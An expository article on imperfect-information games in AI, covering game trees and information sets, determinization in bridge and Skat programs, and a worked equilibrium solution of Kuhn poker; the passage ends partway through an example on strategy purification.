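# Imperfect-information games as a problem for AI: hidden information, sequential play and constant-sum scoring

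## Five properties that define the class

In an imperfect-information game, at least one player must at some point act without knowing everything that has happened so far. In poker, the usual example, a player sees their own cards and every bet, but not the cards in the other hands. Stratego and bridge are also imperfect-information games, as is Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Ordinary chess and Go are not, because both players see the whole board.

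Much of the AI research on such games concerns a narrower class with four more properties: the players move in sequence, they cannot make binding agreements, the game is finite, and the scores always add up to the same total. These properties are independent, and a familiar game may have some of them but not others.

The definitions come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. John von Neumann published its founding paper in 1928. In the preface to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern listed "parallel or opposite interest, perfect or imperfect information" among the questions the theory had to handle, along with the influence of chance. Kuhn (1953), in *Extensive games and the problem of information*, gave the game tree the general form that researchers still use. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information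 Games* (2026) uses a definition with the same parts.

### The game tree

A game tree shows every way a game can go. It starts at the root, and each point has one branch for every action available to the player to move. A history is the full sequence of moves and chance events from the start of the game to a given point, so every point in the tree stands for exactly one history. A history contains more than a position does, because two different orders of moves can produce the same chess position but are still different histories. At a terminal history, where the game ends, each player receives a numerical payoff.

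Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows what hidden information does. Two players each put down a penny. If the pennies match, player 1 pays player 2 a dollar; if they differ, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar. Slantchev (2009), in *Game Theory*, draws one version as a tree of two moves, in which player 2 moves without seeing player 1's penny:

```
                    Player 1
                  /          \
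              heads           tails
              /                  \
        Player 2 . . . . . . . Player 2
         /    \                 /    \
     heads    tails         heads    tails
    (-1,+1)  (+1,-1)       (+1,-1)  (-1,+1)
```

The numbers at the bottom are the payoffs, player 1's first. The dotted line joins the two points where player 2 might be, and shows that player 2 cannot tell which one the game has reached. Game theorists use the term "information set" for all the histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. Player 2 has one information set here, with two histories in it.

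Without the dotted line, player 2 can see the first penny. The moves and payoffs are unchanged, but player 2 now has two information sets of one history each, and can copy player 1 and collect a dollar every time.

The same actions must be available at every history in an information set. Farina (2024) explains in *Foundations of extensive-form games* that players always know what they are allowed to do, so a difference in the available actions would reveal which history had occurred.

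Matching pennies involves no luck, but a card game that Slantchev borrows from the economist Roger Myerson does. Each player puts a dollar in the pot, and player 1 privately draws a card from a deck that is half red and half black. Player 1 then either folds or raises by a dollar. After a raise, player 2 either passes, which gives player 1 the pot, or adds a dollar too. If player 1 folds or player 2 adds the dollar, player 1 takes the pot with a red card and player 2 takes it with a black one. The tree treats the draw as a move by an extra player called chance, or nature, who has no payoff and follows fixed probabilities that everyone knows. Player 1 has two information sets, one for each colour, while player 2 has only one, which contains the histories "black, raise" and "red, raise".

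A strategy assigns a probability to every legal action at each of a player's information sets. Machine learning papers usually call it a "policy". It must cover the whole tree, including situations that the player's own earlier choices would rule out. A strategy that never randomises is a pure strategy, and the number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of actions at the player's information sets. In the sighted version of matching pennies, player 2 has two information sets with two actions each, which gives four pure strategies: always heads, always tails, copy player 1, and do the opposite. In the blind version, player 2 has only two, heads and tails. Copying player 1 is not a strategy there, because it would require different actions at two histories that player 2 cannot tell apart.

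A best response is a strategy that scores as well as possible against a fixed opposing strategy. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability *p*. Player 2 then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average by showing heads, and 1 − 2*p* by showing tails. Heads is the best response if *p* is above one half, and tails is the best response if *p* is below one half. At exactly one half, both choices earn zero, so any strategy for player 2 is a best response.

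In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Blind matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players show heads half the time. If player 1 favoured heads even slightly, player 2 would show heads every time, and player 1 would then do better by switching to tails. The same reasoning rules out any other uneven mix by either player. Each player averages zero at the equilibrium, so hiding the penny gains player 1 a dollar a round compared with showing it. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise.

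### The five definitions

A game has imperfect information if at least one information set contains more than one history, and perfect information if every information set contains exactly one. One information set with two histories, anywhere in the tree, is enough to make information imperfect, regardless of how much is hidden or from how many players. A player at such a point has to consider the different histories that could have led there. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) treats the ability to reconstruct those possible histories as a requirement for reasoning about play in such games.

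Play is sequential when moves happen over time and players can react to what they have seen of earlier ones, which is how Etessami (2016), in *Games in Extensive Form*, describes chess, poker and bargaining. A game that can be drawn as a tree is not necessarily sequential in this sense. Slantchev lists five timings for matching pennies: either player goes first and the other looks, either goes first and the other does not look, or both move at once. The three timings in which nobody looks are the same game, because an order of moves that no one can observe does not affect anyone's decision. This is also why artint.info's *Representations of Games* counts simultaneous moves as a kind of imperfect information. Matching pennies without looking therefore has hidden information but is not sequential, even if its tree shows one player moving first.

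In a non-cooperative game, each player acts independently. Nash contrasts this with cooperative games, in which players may communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. The key difference is enforcement, since later theorists allow conversation in a non-cooperative game, as another kind of move, as long as promises are not binding. Nash considered poker the most obvious application because the accepted ethics of the game forbid players to team up.

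Slantchev defines a finite game as one with finitely many players, finitely many actions, and histories of finite length. Kuhn (2003), in *Lectures on the Theory of Games*, calls whatever bounds the length a "stop rule". In tic-tac-toe the nine squares limit the length, while chess needs special rules against endless repetition. Backgammon has no such rule, so strictly speaking it is finite only with an added limit on its length. Kuhn's example of an infinite game is a duel in which each duellist may fire at any instant within some interval.

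A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs add up to the same total at every terminal history, and zero-sum if that total is zero. For two players, the zero-sum condition is *u*₁(*z*) = −*u*₂(*z*) for every terminal history *z*, the form that *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) uses. The two terms differ mostly in how payoffs are counted. Chess with one point for a win and half a point each for a draw has a constant total of one. Subtracting half a point from both scores makes it zero-sum without giving either player a reason to choose a different move.

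All the games below are non-cooperative in Nash's sense, and all are finite, with the reservation about backgammon. They differ in the other properties and in whether they involve chance.

| Game | Hidden information | Chance | Sequential | Constant-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Backgammon | No | Yes, dice that both players see | Yes | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Yes, the opponent's simultaneous choice | No | No | Yes |
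| Fog of War chess | Yes, most of the opponent's pieces | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-player poker, with no fee to the house | Yes, the opponent's cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hanabi | Yes, each player's own cards | Yes | Yes | No, the players share one score |

Only Fog of War chess and two-player poker have all five properties. Hanabi, a card game in which players hold their hands facing outward and give one another hints, lacks only the constant sum, since everyone wins or loses together. Players call it cooperative for the same reason, but game theorists classify it as non-cooperative because no outside party enforces agreements between players.

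### Chance, forgetting and unknown rules

Imperfect information depends on what players can see and is distinct from randomness, though people often confuse the two. Two of Slantchev's variants of matching pennies show the difference. In the first, a die roll determines who goes first, and the second player sees the first player's penny. This game has a chance move but no hidden information. In the other variant, the die roll determines whether a match costs player 1 one dollar or two. Only player 1 sees the roll, and neither player sees the other's penny. Player 2's information set therefore contains four histories, one for each combination of stake and player 1's penny.

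A game can also have hidden information without chance. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) points out that Fog of War chess has no chance moves. A player can still be very uncertain about the board, but all of that uncertainty comes from the opponent's unseen choices. Some authors do not call backgammon a game of perfect information because nobody knows the dice before they land. It is one under the definition based on information sets, because players know exactly what has happened whenever they have to move.

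A player has perfect recall if they never forget what they have seen or done, and imperfect recall otherwise. Slantchev describes three ways recall can fail: a player forgets which action they took, whether they have moved at all, or something they once knew about where they were in the game. The best-known example is a drunk driver who cannot remember whether they have already passed the exit. A player who forgets can no longer tell apart histories they could once distinguish, so every game with imperfect recall also has imperfect information. But a game can have imperfect information without imperfect recall, as in poker, where a player who remembers everything still cannot see an opponent's hand.

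Imperfect and incomplete information are easy to confuse, partly because the words are near-synonyms. Harsanyi (1967) distinguishes them in a footnote to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Players have imperfect information when they do not know all the earlier moves, including the moves of chance, and incomplete information when they do not fully know the rules, which here cover what the other players want, what they can do, and how much they know. Poker has imperfect information, but that information is complete because everyone at the table knows how the game works and what the pot is worth.

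Harsanyi's example of incomplete information is two firms competing on price, each unsure of the other's costs and finances. Firm 1's best price depends on what firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, what it thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the theory's slow progress up to then.

Harsanyi solved this problem by adding chance moves at the start of the game. Before either firm sets a price, these moves determine each firm's costs and finances, and how much it will learn about its rival. Each firm sees only its own draws, but both know the probabilities behind all of them. Both firms now know the rules but, like poker players, don't know the outcome of an earlier chance move. This turns a game of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information. Harsanyi also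 described the same mathematics in a second way, in which chance picks each player from a population of possible "types", and players know only their own type.

The conversion is so standard that readers can tell little about a paper's mathematics from whether its title uses "incomplete" or "imperfect". *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, for instance, defines its games by a finite tree with chance moves and information sets, just as papers on imperfect information do.

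The device rests on the assumption that all the players' beliefs come from a single probability distribution, which they all know. This holds in a card game because the deck supplies the distribution. Two rival firms have no such shared source, and their beliefs about each other may not fit any common distribution. Harsanyi devoted a later part of the work to games in which the players' beliefs are inconsistent in this way.

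## Why a position has no value of its own

A chess program chooses a move by searching through its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on for as long as time allows, and scoring each position where the search stops. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the best score among its successors if the program is to move, and the worst if the opponent is. Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a program of this kind, Turochamp, in 1948. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* traces the development from Turochamp to the programs that mastered chess and Go.

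The method relies on every position having a value that depends only on what can happen next. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues note in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) that this holds in any two-player zero-sum game with perfect information. The value is the result when both players follow an equilibrium from that position onwards, regardless of how they got there or what they would have done in some other position. Researchers were able to solve all of checkers by splitting it into independent parts, as Brown and Sandholm point out in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017).

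With hidden information, a position no longer has a value of its own, and a variant of rock-paper-scissors used by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues shows why. The winner takes one point from the loser, or two if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against that mix, rock loses one point to paper 40% of the time and wins two from scissors 20%, so it averages zero. Paper and scissors also average zero.

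Suppose player 1 moves first, unseen by the opponent, and looks one move ahead as a chess program would, using the equilibrium values. The search finds a value of zero after rock, paper or scissors, which isn't enough to work out the equilibrium frequencies of 40, 40 and 20 percent. Judged by these values, choosing rock every time is as good as any other strategy, but an opponent who notices will answer with paper every time. Rock is worth zero only while player 1 chooses it with the right frequency, whereas a good chess move stays good however often a player makes it.

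### The coin game

Brown and Sandholm's zero-sum coin game shows that the right move can also depend on parts of the game that the players never reach. Player 1 sees how a fair coin lands, then either sells it or plays. Selling gives player 1 +0.5 if the coin shows heads and −0.5 if it shows tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 has to guess the side without seeing it. Player 1 loses one unit if the guess is right and gains one if it is wrong.

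Let *q* be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. If the coin shows heads, playing earns player 1 −*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 2*q* on average. If it shows tails, playing earns 2*q* − 1. Player 1 can average zero by always selling, so player 2 cannot do better than hold player 1 to zero. That requires playing to be no more profitable than selling on either side of the coin:

- With heads, 1 − 2*q* ≤ 0.5, so *q* ≥ 1/4.
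- With tails, 2*q* − 1 ≤ −0.5, so *q* ≤ 1/4.

Player 2 must therefore guess heads exactly a quarter of the time. If player 2 guesses heads with any other probability *q*, a player 1 who responds optimally wins an average of |*q* − 1/4| per game. Against that opponent, player 2 loses an average of 0.75 per game by always guessing heads and 0.25 by always guessing tails.

Swapping the sale prices, so that heads sells for −0.5 and tails for +0.5, changes the conditions to 1 − 2*q* ≤ −0.5 and 2*q* − 1 ≤ 0.5, which give *q* = 3/4. But everything from player 2's turn onwards stays the same, because the prices apply only when player 1 sells and player 2 never gets to guess.

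A program that analyzed the guess in isolation would treat the coin as fair and the stakes as equal. It would guess heads half the time, the only frequency that guarantees an average of zero whichever side is up. Player 1 would then sell every head for 0.5 and play every tail for an average of zero, earning 0.25 a game on average instead of 0.

Correct beliefs about the coin are not enough for player 2 either. Suppose player 1 plays every time, whatever the coin shows. Player 2 then correctly believes that heads and tails are equally likely, and under that belief every way of guessing has the same expected payoff. But only *q* = 1/4 leaves player 1 with nothing to gain from changing strategy. To find that value, player 2 has to know what player 1 could have earned by selling.

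In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain that the value of a decision depends on how the players will act afterwards, how they acted before, and how they would have acted in situations that did not arise. For instance, a poker player's bet with a strong hand earns more if the opponent knows that the player sometimes bets with a weak one. The next section calculates how often to bet with a weak hand.

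### Giving values to beliefs

Positions can have values again if they include more information. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain this with a card game in which each player holds one private card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probabilities of folding, calling and raising with each possible card, 156 numbers in all. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities for the player's actual card.

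Everyone hears the announcements, so after each action everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of every card in either hand. If the players in the original game know each other's strategies, the two versions are strategically identical, but the version with announcements has no private information. A position in that version is a public belief state, which consists of what everyone has observed and the probability of each private situation. In this game, that means 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Every public belief state in a two-player zero-sum game has a unique value, but the public events alone do not determine one. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) also proves that such beliefs are enough to compute optimal values.

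These values take much more computation to work with than those of chess. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrates the calculation with rock-paper-scissors, at the point where the first player has chosen and the second has not. The calculation takes the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors as input and returns four numbers, one for each choice the first player may have made and one for the second player. Sokota and colleagues note that the computation required grows with the amount of hidden information. A Texas hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, while the pieces in Stratego can have more than 10³³ arrangements.

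Even then, knowing the value isn't enough to find the right strategy. In the coin game, an even belief about the coin has a value of zero, but player 2 can't work out from that value that they should guess heads a quarter of the time. Safe subgame solving, explained in a later section, deals with this by tracking what the opponent could have earned elsewhere.

### Determinization

An older approach, determinization, does without these beliefs. It guesses the hidden facts, solves the open game that results, and averages the results over many guesses. David Levy proposed it for bridge in 1989, and *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2001) describes the first strong program to use it. Researchers usually call this version Perfect Information Monte Carlo search.

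In bridge, two partnerships compete for tricks. Each player contributes one card to a trick, and the best card wins it. One player, called the declarer, must win a promised number of tricks (the contract) using their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up on the table. To choose a card, the bridge program GIB deals the unseen cards at random, usually 50 times, in ways that fit the bidding and play so far. It solves each deal as if all four hands were face up and plays the card with the highest total score across the deals.

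In 1998 Ian Frank and David Basin identified two faults in this method. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (2010) that looking at more deals fixes neither.

The first is strategy fusion. The method solves each deal separately, so it can plan a different move for each one, even where the player will not know which deal is real. Ginsberg gives an example in which the declarer's contract depends on a missing queen that either opponent, West or East, is equally likely to hold:

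| Line of play | Queen with West | Queen with East | Calculated chance | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assume West has it | Succeeds | Fails | 50% | 50% |
| B: assume East has it | Fails | Succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| C: put off the guess | Succeeds | Succeeds | 100% | 50%, if nothing new comes to light |
| D: a line that works either way | Succeeds | Succeeds | 100% | 100% |

Line C looks perfect because the declarer can see the queen in every face-up deal and so always guesses right later. GIB would choose at random between C and D. The method also never makes a play to gain information, because all the cards are already visible in each deal it solves.

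Strategy fusion can also make an opponent look too strong. In *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024) add a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors, which lets the first player leave with a score of −0.6. Playing is better because the second player cannot see the first player's choice, so the game is worth zero. But if the choice is visible, the second player can beat rock, paper or scissors every time. All three moves then appear to be worth −1, so a determinizing player leaves and needlessly loses 0.6.

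The second fault, non-locality, occurs in the coin game. An opponent with private information can steer towards the parts of the game that suit them, so the value of a position depends on which alternatives they turned down to reach it. Long and colleagues describe a game with two possible deals, in which only the opponent knows which is real. The opponent can win immediately in the first deal, but in the second has to let the other player move to avoid an immediate loss. A player who gets to move can therefore infer that the second deal is real, but determinization gives both deals equal weight and picks a move at random.

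Programs can reduce non-locality by giving more weight to deals that fit the opponents' behaviour. GIB discards deals in which the players would have bid differently. If an opponent does not play a certain king when withholding it would usually be a mistake, GIB also lowers the probability that they have it. *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (2019) reports that such inferences seem to improve play overall but make a program more exploitable, because a clever opponent can mislead it.

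### Why it works in bridge and Skat

These faults make determinization less accurate in practice. In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998) tested it on a large set of bridge problems, and it solved 66% of them. A method they designed for hidden information solved over 95% and helped them find five errors in the expert text the problems came from.

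Yet determinization transformed computer bridge. In 1994 the world champion Bob Hamman said of bridge programs, "They would have to improve to be hopeless." Ginsberg introduced GIB in 1998 and tested it on 180 problems from a commercial training program. GIB solved 100, while Bridge Baron, an established rival, solved 33. Most of GIB's mistakes came from failing to combine several chances, as in line D. That year GIB also entered a card-play contest in a field of 34 of the world's best players, leading at the halfway point and finishing twelfth. Every other competitive bridge program soon switched to similar methods.

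Determinization also produced expert-level programs for Skat, a German game for three players with a 32-card deck, in which one player competes against the other two. Long and colleagues set out to explain why a method with such clear faults did so well. They proposed three features of a game that researchers can measure without solving it:

- Leaf correlation is the probability that the last choice in a game makes no difference, because every option leads to the same result.
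- Bias is the probability that the game favours one particular player.
- Disambiguation is how quickly a player's information sets shrink during play. In a trick-taking game every card played reveals something, while in poker the private cards stay hidden until the end.

The researchers then generated small artificial games in which they could set each feature separately. Each game had eight moves with two options per move, and each player had eight possible private situations. For every combination of settings, they created 10,000 games and matched determinization against a player following a Nash equilibrium. They also tested a player who moved at random, for comparison.

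Determinization did worst when leaf correlation was low, probably because of strategy fusion. If the last move can always still win the game, a search that assumes full knowledge by then will treat the earlier moves as unimportant. Bias had a small effect, with lopsided games slightly easier. Determinization lost most to the equilibrium player at middling levels of disambiguation, because in games that reveal almost no hidden information, luck matters so much that even random play does fairly well. But determinization's advantage over random play grew steadily as disambiguation rose.

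Skat and Hearts, another trick-taking game, had leaf correlations between 0.8 and nearly 1, and disambiguation of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In artificial games with similar settings, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, determinization lost only about 0.1 points a game to the equilibrium player.

Long and colleagues also measured directly how much determinization loses in Skat endings. About 15% of games were still undecided with three tricks to go. In a sample of 3,000 of these, determinization lost an average of 0.42 tournament points a deal compared with a near-equilibrium solution. Spread over all deals, that is about 11 points in a 180-deal tournament, where luck and everything else produce a standard deviation of 778. The measurement covers only the last three tricks because a full game of Skat was far too large to solve.

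Kuhn poker, a three-card game, is very different, with a disambiguation of zero and a leaf correlation of 0.5. Determinization still earned the equilibrium payoff against an equilibrium player. Against a best response, however, it lost 0.166 bets a game when moving second, where an equilibrium strategy would have won 0.056. So a strategy that does well against sound opponents may still lose to one who studies it. Long and colleagues left open how exploitable determinization is in larger games.

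Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, has since tested this in Legends of Code and Magic, a collectible card game made for AI competitions. At the start of a battle, there are about 2¹⁰¹ possibilities for the opponent's hidden cards. Rubin's program combines determinization with a neural network that imitates the competition's runner-up. With identical decks, it won 51.35% of 10,000 games against the champion, ByteRL, which does not search. Without search, the network won 26.8%.

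Rubin then trained attackers specifically to beat each program. The attackers eventually won about 90% of games against ByteRL, but 62% and 69% against two versions of the search. Those versions knew the opponent's deck list, unlike the program in the 10,000-game match, so they may be harder to beat. Rubin also argues that the game has the features Long and colleagues found favourable, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because Rubin measured leaf correlation by whether two possible deals have the same winner, not by whether the last move matters. The game's bias was also close to neutral, which was a slight disadvantage in the artificial games.

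### Repairs

Most repairs try to stop the search from planning a different move for each deal. Ginsberg had GIB score a line of play by the set of deals in which it succeeds, rather than by its average number of tricks. This distinguishes line C from line D, but it gained only about 0.1 International Match Points (the standard measure in bridge) per deal. The gap between an average club player and an expert is about 1.5 points per deal.

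Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search, which Peter Cowling and colleagues introduced in 2012, builds one search tree for all the deals. It draws a new deal for each pass through the tree, but records the results by what the player can observe. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to programs like AlphaZero, which use a neural network to score positions. Its search follows the same sequence of moves in several possible positions at once, drops any in which a move is illegal, and averages the network's scores for the rest. In Phantom Go, where players cannot see each other's stones, it won 88% of games, compared with 59% for an earlier program based on determinization that faced the same opponents. In Dark Hex, which also hides the opponent's stones, it won 82%, compared with 68% for the earlier program. The network still scores each position with all the stones in view,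 so the method reduces strategy fusion but does not remove it.

Arjonilla and colleagues instead have their program reason with hidden information for the first few moves, and only then evaluate positions with everything revealed. They prove that looking further ahead before revealing everything never increases the number of information sets with strategy fusion, and that searching to the end of a finite game eliminates it. But the program is then solving the original game, which requires all the computation that determinization was meant to avoid.

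Other methods involve similar compromises. In *Optimizing αμ*, Cazenave, Legras and Ventos (2021) work on a bridge algorithm that addresses both strategy fusion and non-locality but still assumes that the opponents can see every card. They also note that recursive Monte Carlo search, which uses one layer of sampling to improve another, plays bridge and Skat better than determinization but takes much longer.

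Two recent programs still guess the hidden facts but no longer choose moves by solving the open games. Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, samples possible positions and computes an approximate equilibrium across them. It uses Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess, only to score positions at the edge of its search. Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues built, uses a neural network to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It then tries its candidate moves in each arrangement, playing both sides with the strategy it learned for the hidden-information game. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

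## Why good play must be random: Kuhn poker worked out

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) cut poker down to two players and three cards, making it small enough to solve by hand. Researchers still test programs on it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a poker program to exploit weak opponents, uses Kuhn's solution as a reference opponent.

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip, the ante, in the pot and draws a card. The third card stays face down. Player 1 then either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip.

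- If player 1 bets, player 2 either calls by adding a chip too or folds.
- If player 1 checks, player 2 can check as well, which ends the betting, or bet. After a bet, player 1 calls or folds.

A player who folds loses the ante. Otherwise the player with the higher card wins one chip if nobody bet, or two if one player bet and the other called. With six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, the game can play out in only thirty ways.

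Some decisions are easy. A player with the jack should never call, and a player with the king always should. Player 2 should also bet the king after a check. Neither player gains by betting the queen, because an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call. That leaves five unknown probabilities:

- *a*, that player 1 bets the jack
- *k*, that player 1 bets the king
- *d*, that player 1 calls with the queen after checking
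- *b*, that player 2 bets the jack after a check
- *c*, that player 2 calls a bet with the queen

### Making the opponent indifferent

As in matching pennies, each player chooses probabilities that make the opponent's two options equally good. If one were better, the opponent would choose it every time.

Start with player 2's bluffs. Suppose player 1 has checked the queen and player 2 bets. Player 2 was equally likely to draw the king, which always bets here, or the jack, which bets with probability *b*. Calling wins two chips from the jack and loses two to the king, while folding loses one. The two options are equal when

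(2*b* − 2) / (1 + *b*) = −1, which gives *b* = 1/3.

Player 1 would fold every queen if player 2 bluffed less often, and would call with every queen if player 2 bluffed more often.

Player 2's calls with the queen have to make player 1 indifferent about bluffing with the jack. Checking the jack always loses one chip. Betting it loses two against the king. Against the queen, it wins one if player 2 folds and loses two if player 2 calls. So

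½(−2) + ½[(1 − *c*) − 2*c*] = −1, which gives *c* = 1/3.

The same reasoning applies to player 1. When player 2 has the queen and faces a bet, calling and folding are equal if

(2*a* − 2*k*) / (*a* + *k*) = −1, which gives *k* = 3*a*.

Player 1 must therefore bet the king three times as often as the jack. Finally, suppose player 2 has the jack and player 1 has checked. Player 1 has either the queen or a king that they chose not to bet, which happens with probability 1 − 3*a*. Checking loses player 2 one chip. Bluffing loses two against the king and averages 1 − 3*d* against the queen, so

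[(1 − 3*d*) − 2(1 − 3*a*)] / (2 − 3*a*) = −1, which gives *d* = *a* + 1/3.

The equations leave *a* free to take any value from 0 to 1/3, the upper limit being 1/3 because 3*a* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Player 1 therefore has a solution for each value of *a* in this range, while player 2 has only one solution.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bets at the start | *a* | Never | 3*a* |
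| Player 1 calls after checking | Never | *a* + 1/3 | Always |
| Player 2 bets after a check | 1/3 | Never | Always |
| Player 2 calls a bet | Never | 1/3 | Always |

Against player 2's solution, player 1 loses an average of one chip with the jack and 1/3 with the queen. The king wins 7/6 whether player 1 bets it or checks it, which is why *a* is free to vary. The three cards are equally likely, so the value of the game to player 1 is

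(−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18.

Player 1 loses about one chip every 18 hands. Kuhn found it plausible that this comes from having to act first. If the players alternate seats, the disadvantage cancels out.

### What a bluff is for

Player 2 has to bluff with a third of their jacks because of the size of the bet and the number of cards. The derivation above doesn't involve nerves, facial expressions or reputations, although Kuhn wrote that people generally regarded poker as partly psychological and supposed that bluffing put it beyond the reach of mathematics.

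At equilibrium, player 1 loses an average of one chip with the jack, whether betting or checking. Bluffing with the jack helps by increasing the average amount player 1 wins with the king.

Suppose player 1 follows the solution with *a* = 1/3, betting every king and a third of the jacks, and then stops bluffing but changes nothing else. Against an equilibrium opponent, this makes no difference, and player 1 still loses 1/18 a hand. But an opponent who notices will realise that every bet means a king, and will fold every queen. The king then wins only one chip instead of 7/6, and player 1's average becomes

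(−1 − 1/3 + 1) / 3 = −1/9,

which is twice the equilibrium loss.

Bluffing can be worth much more when players can choose the size of their bets. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes a game analysed by Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen. Player 1 is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and knows which it is. Player 1 can bet up to *n* chips into a pot of one chip, and player 2, who doesn't know which hand player 1 has, calls or folds.

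In equilibrium, player 1 bets all *n* chips with every winning hand and some losing hands, however large *n* is. A bluff wins one chip if player 2 folds and loses *n* if player 2 calls, so player 2 has to call with probability 1/(*n* + 1) to make bluffing and checking worth the same to player 1. Player 1 in turn has to bluff with a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of losing hands. With nine chips to bet, player 1 bluffs with 90% of losing hands, player 2 calls 10% of the time, and a winning hand earns an average of 1.9 chips. If player 1 never bluffed, player 2 would always fold and a winning hand would earn only one chip.

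The choice of which hands to bluff with also matters. In Kuhn's game the jack is a better choice than the queen, because a queen can still beat a jack if nobody bets. The choice is subtler in full poker. Claudico, a program that Ganzfried helped build, once bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 with a very weak hand, when three of the shared cards were spades. Ganzfried defends large bluffs in principle but thinks Claudico picked the wrong hand. If Claudico had held a low spade, its opponent would have been less likely to have a strong flush, and so less likely to call.

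Player 1 can also make a strong hand look weak by checking the king. Kuhn called this "underbidding", while *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) uses the poker terms "trap" and "slowplay". If player 1 checks some kings, player 2 risks bluffing against one, so player 1 does not have to call as often with the queen. At *a* = 0, player 1 never bluffs, checks every king and calls with a third of the queens. At *a* = 1/3, player 1 bets every king and has to call with two thirds of the queens.

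### Too little randomness and too much

A player who always does the same thing with the same card makes it easier for an opponent to infer that card. According to Kuhn's table of payoffs, even the best deterministic strategy, in either seat, loses an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand to an opponent who knows it. At equilibrium, player 1 loses only a third as much, and player 2 wins that amount.

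But more randomness is not necessarily safer. In the table below, player 2 changes only how often they bluff with the jack, and player 1 knows that frequency and responds as well as possible.

| Player 2 bluffs with the jack | A best response for player 1 | Player 2's average per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold the queen to a bet, bet the king | −1/18 |
| One third of the time | Any of the equilibrium strategies | +1/18 |
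| Half the time | Call with the queen, check the king | 0 |
| Always | Call with the queen, check the king | −1/6 |

Bluffing half the time is the most unpredictable choice, but it gives up player 2's whole advantage. Randomizing protects a player only if the probabilities are right.

Some games with hidden information need no randomness. Kuhn also solved versions of his poker game with other bet sizes. Suppose the bet is twice the ante and the opponent always folds a queen. A bluff with the jack then wins one ante against a queen and loses three against a king, for an average loss of one ante, the same as checking. Neither player needs to bluff, and the game has a deterministic equilibrium with a value of zero. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* notes that near-optimal deterministic strategies also exist for small poker endgames.

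Randomness matters more in Fog of War chess than in poker, because there are no dealt cards to keep the opponent guessing. An opponent who knows a player's deterministic strategy can work out where every piece is and effectively play ordinary chess, while the player still cannot see the opponent's hidden pieces. For example, after White advances the c-pawn two squares and Black answers with the d-pawn (1. c4 d5), White can gain almost a pawn on average by usually bringing out a knight and occasionally moving the queen to a4, where it threatens the king. No reply protects both Black's king and the d-pawn. Since players get no warning of a check and win by capturing the king, Black sometimes loses on White's third move. Such a loss does not mean that Black played badly, just as folding to a bluff is not necessarily a mistake in poker.

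### Why programs limit their own randomness

The probabilities in Kuhn poker are exact. In larger games, programs usually have to approximate the probabilities, so an action with a low probability may be a necessary bluff or an error in the calculation.

*Strategy Purification and Thresholding* (Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, 2012) proposed two ways to remove such errors. With purification, the program always plays the most probable action, choosing evenly among ties. Thresholding removes only actions whose probability is below some cutoff, such as 15%, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Both are for programs that solve an abstraction, a smaller game made by merging similar situations or leaving out actions, and then use the solution in the real game.

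A small game from the paper shows how purification can help. The numbers are player 1's payoffs, with the paper's adjustable penalty set to −10:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | −1 |

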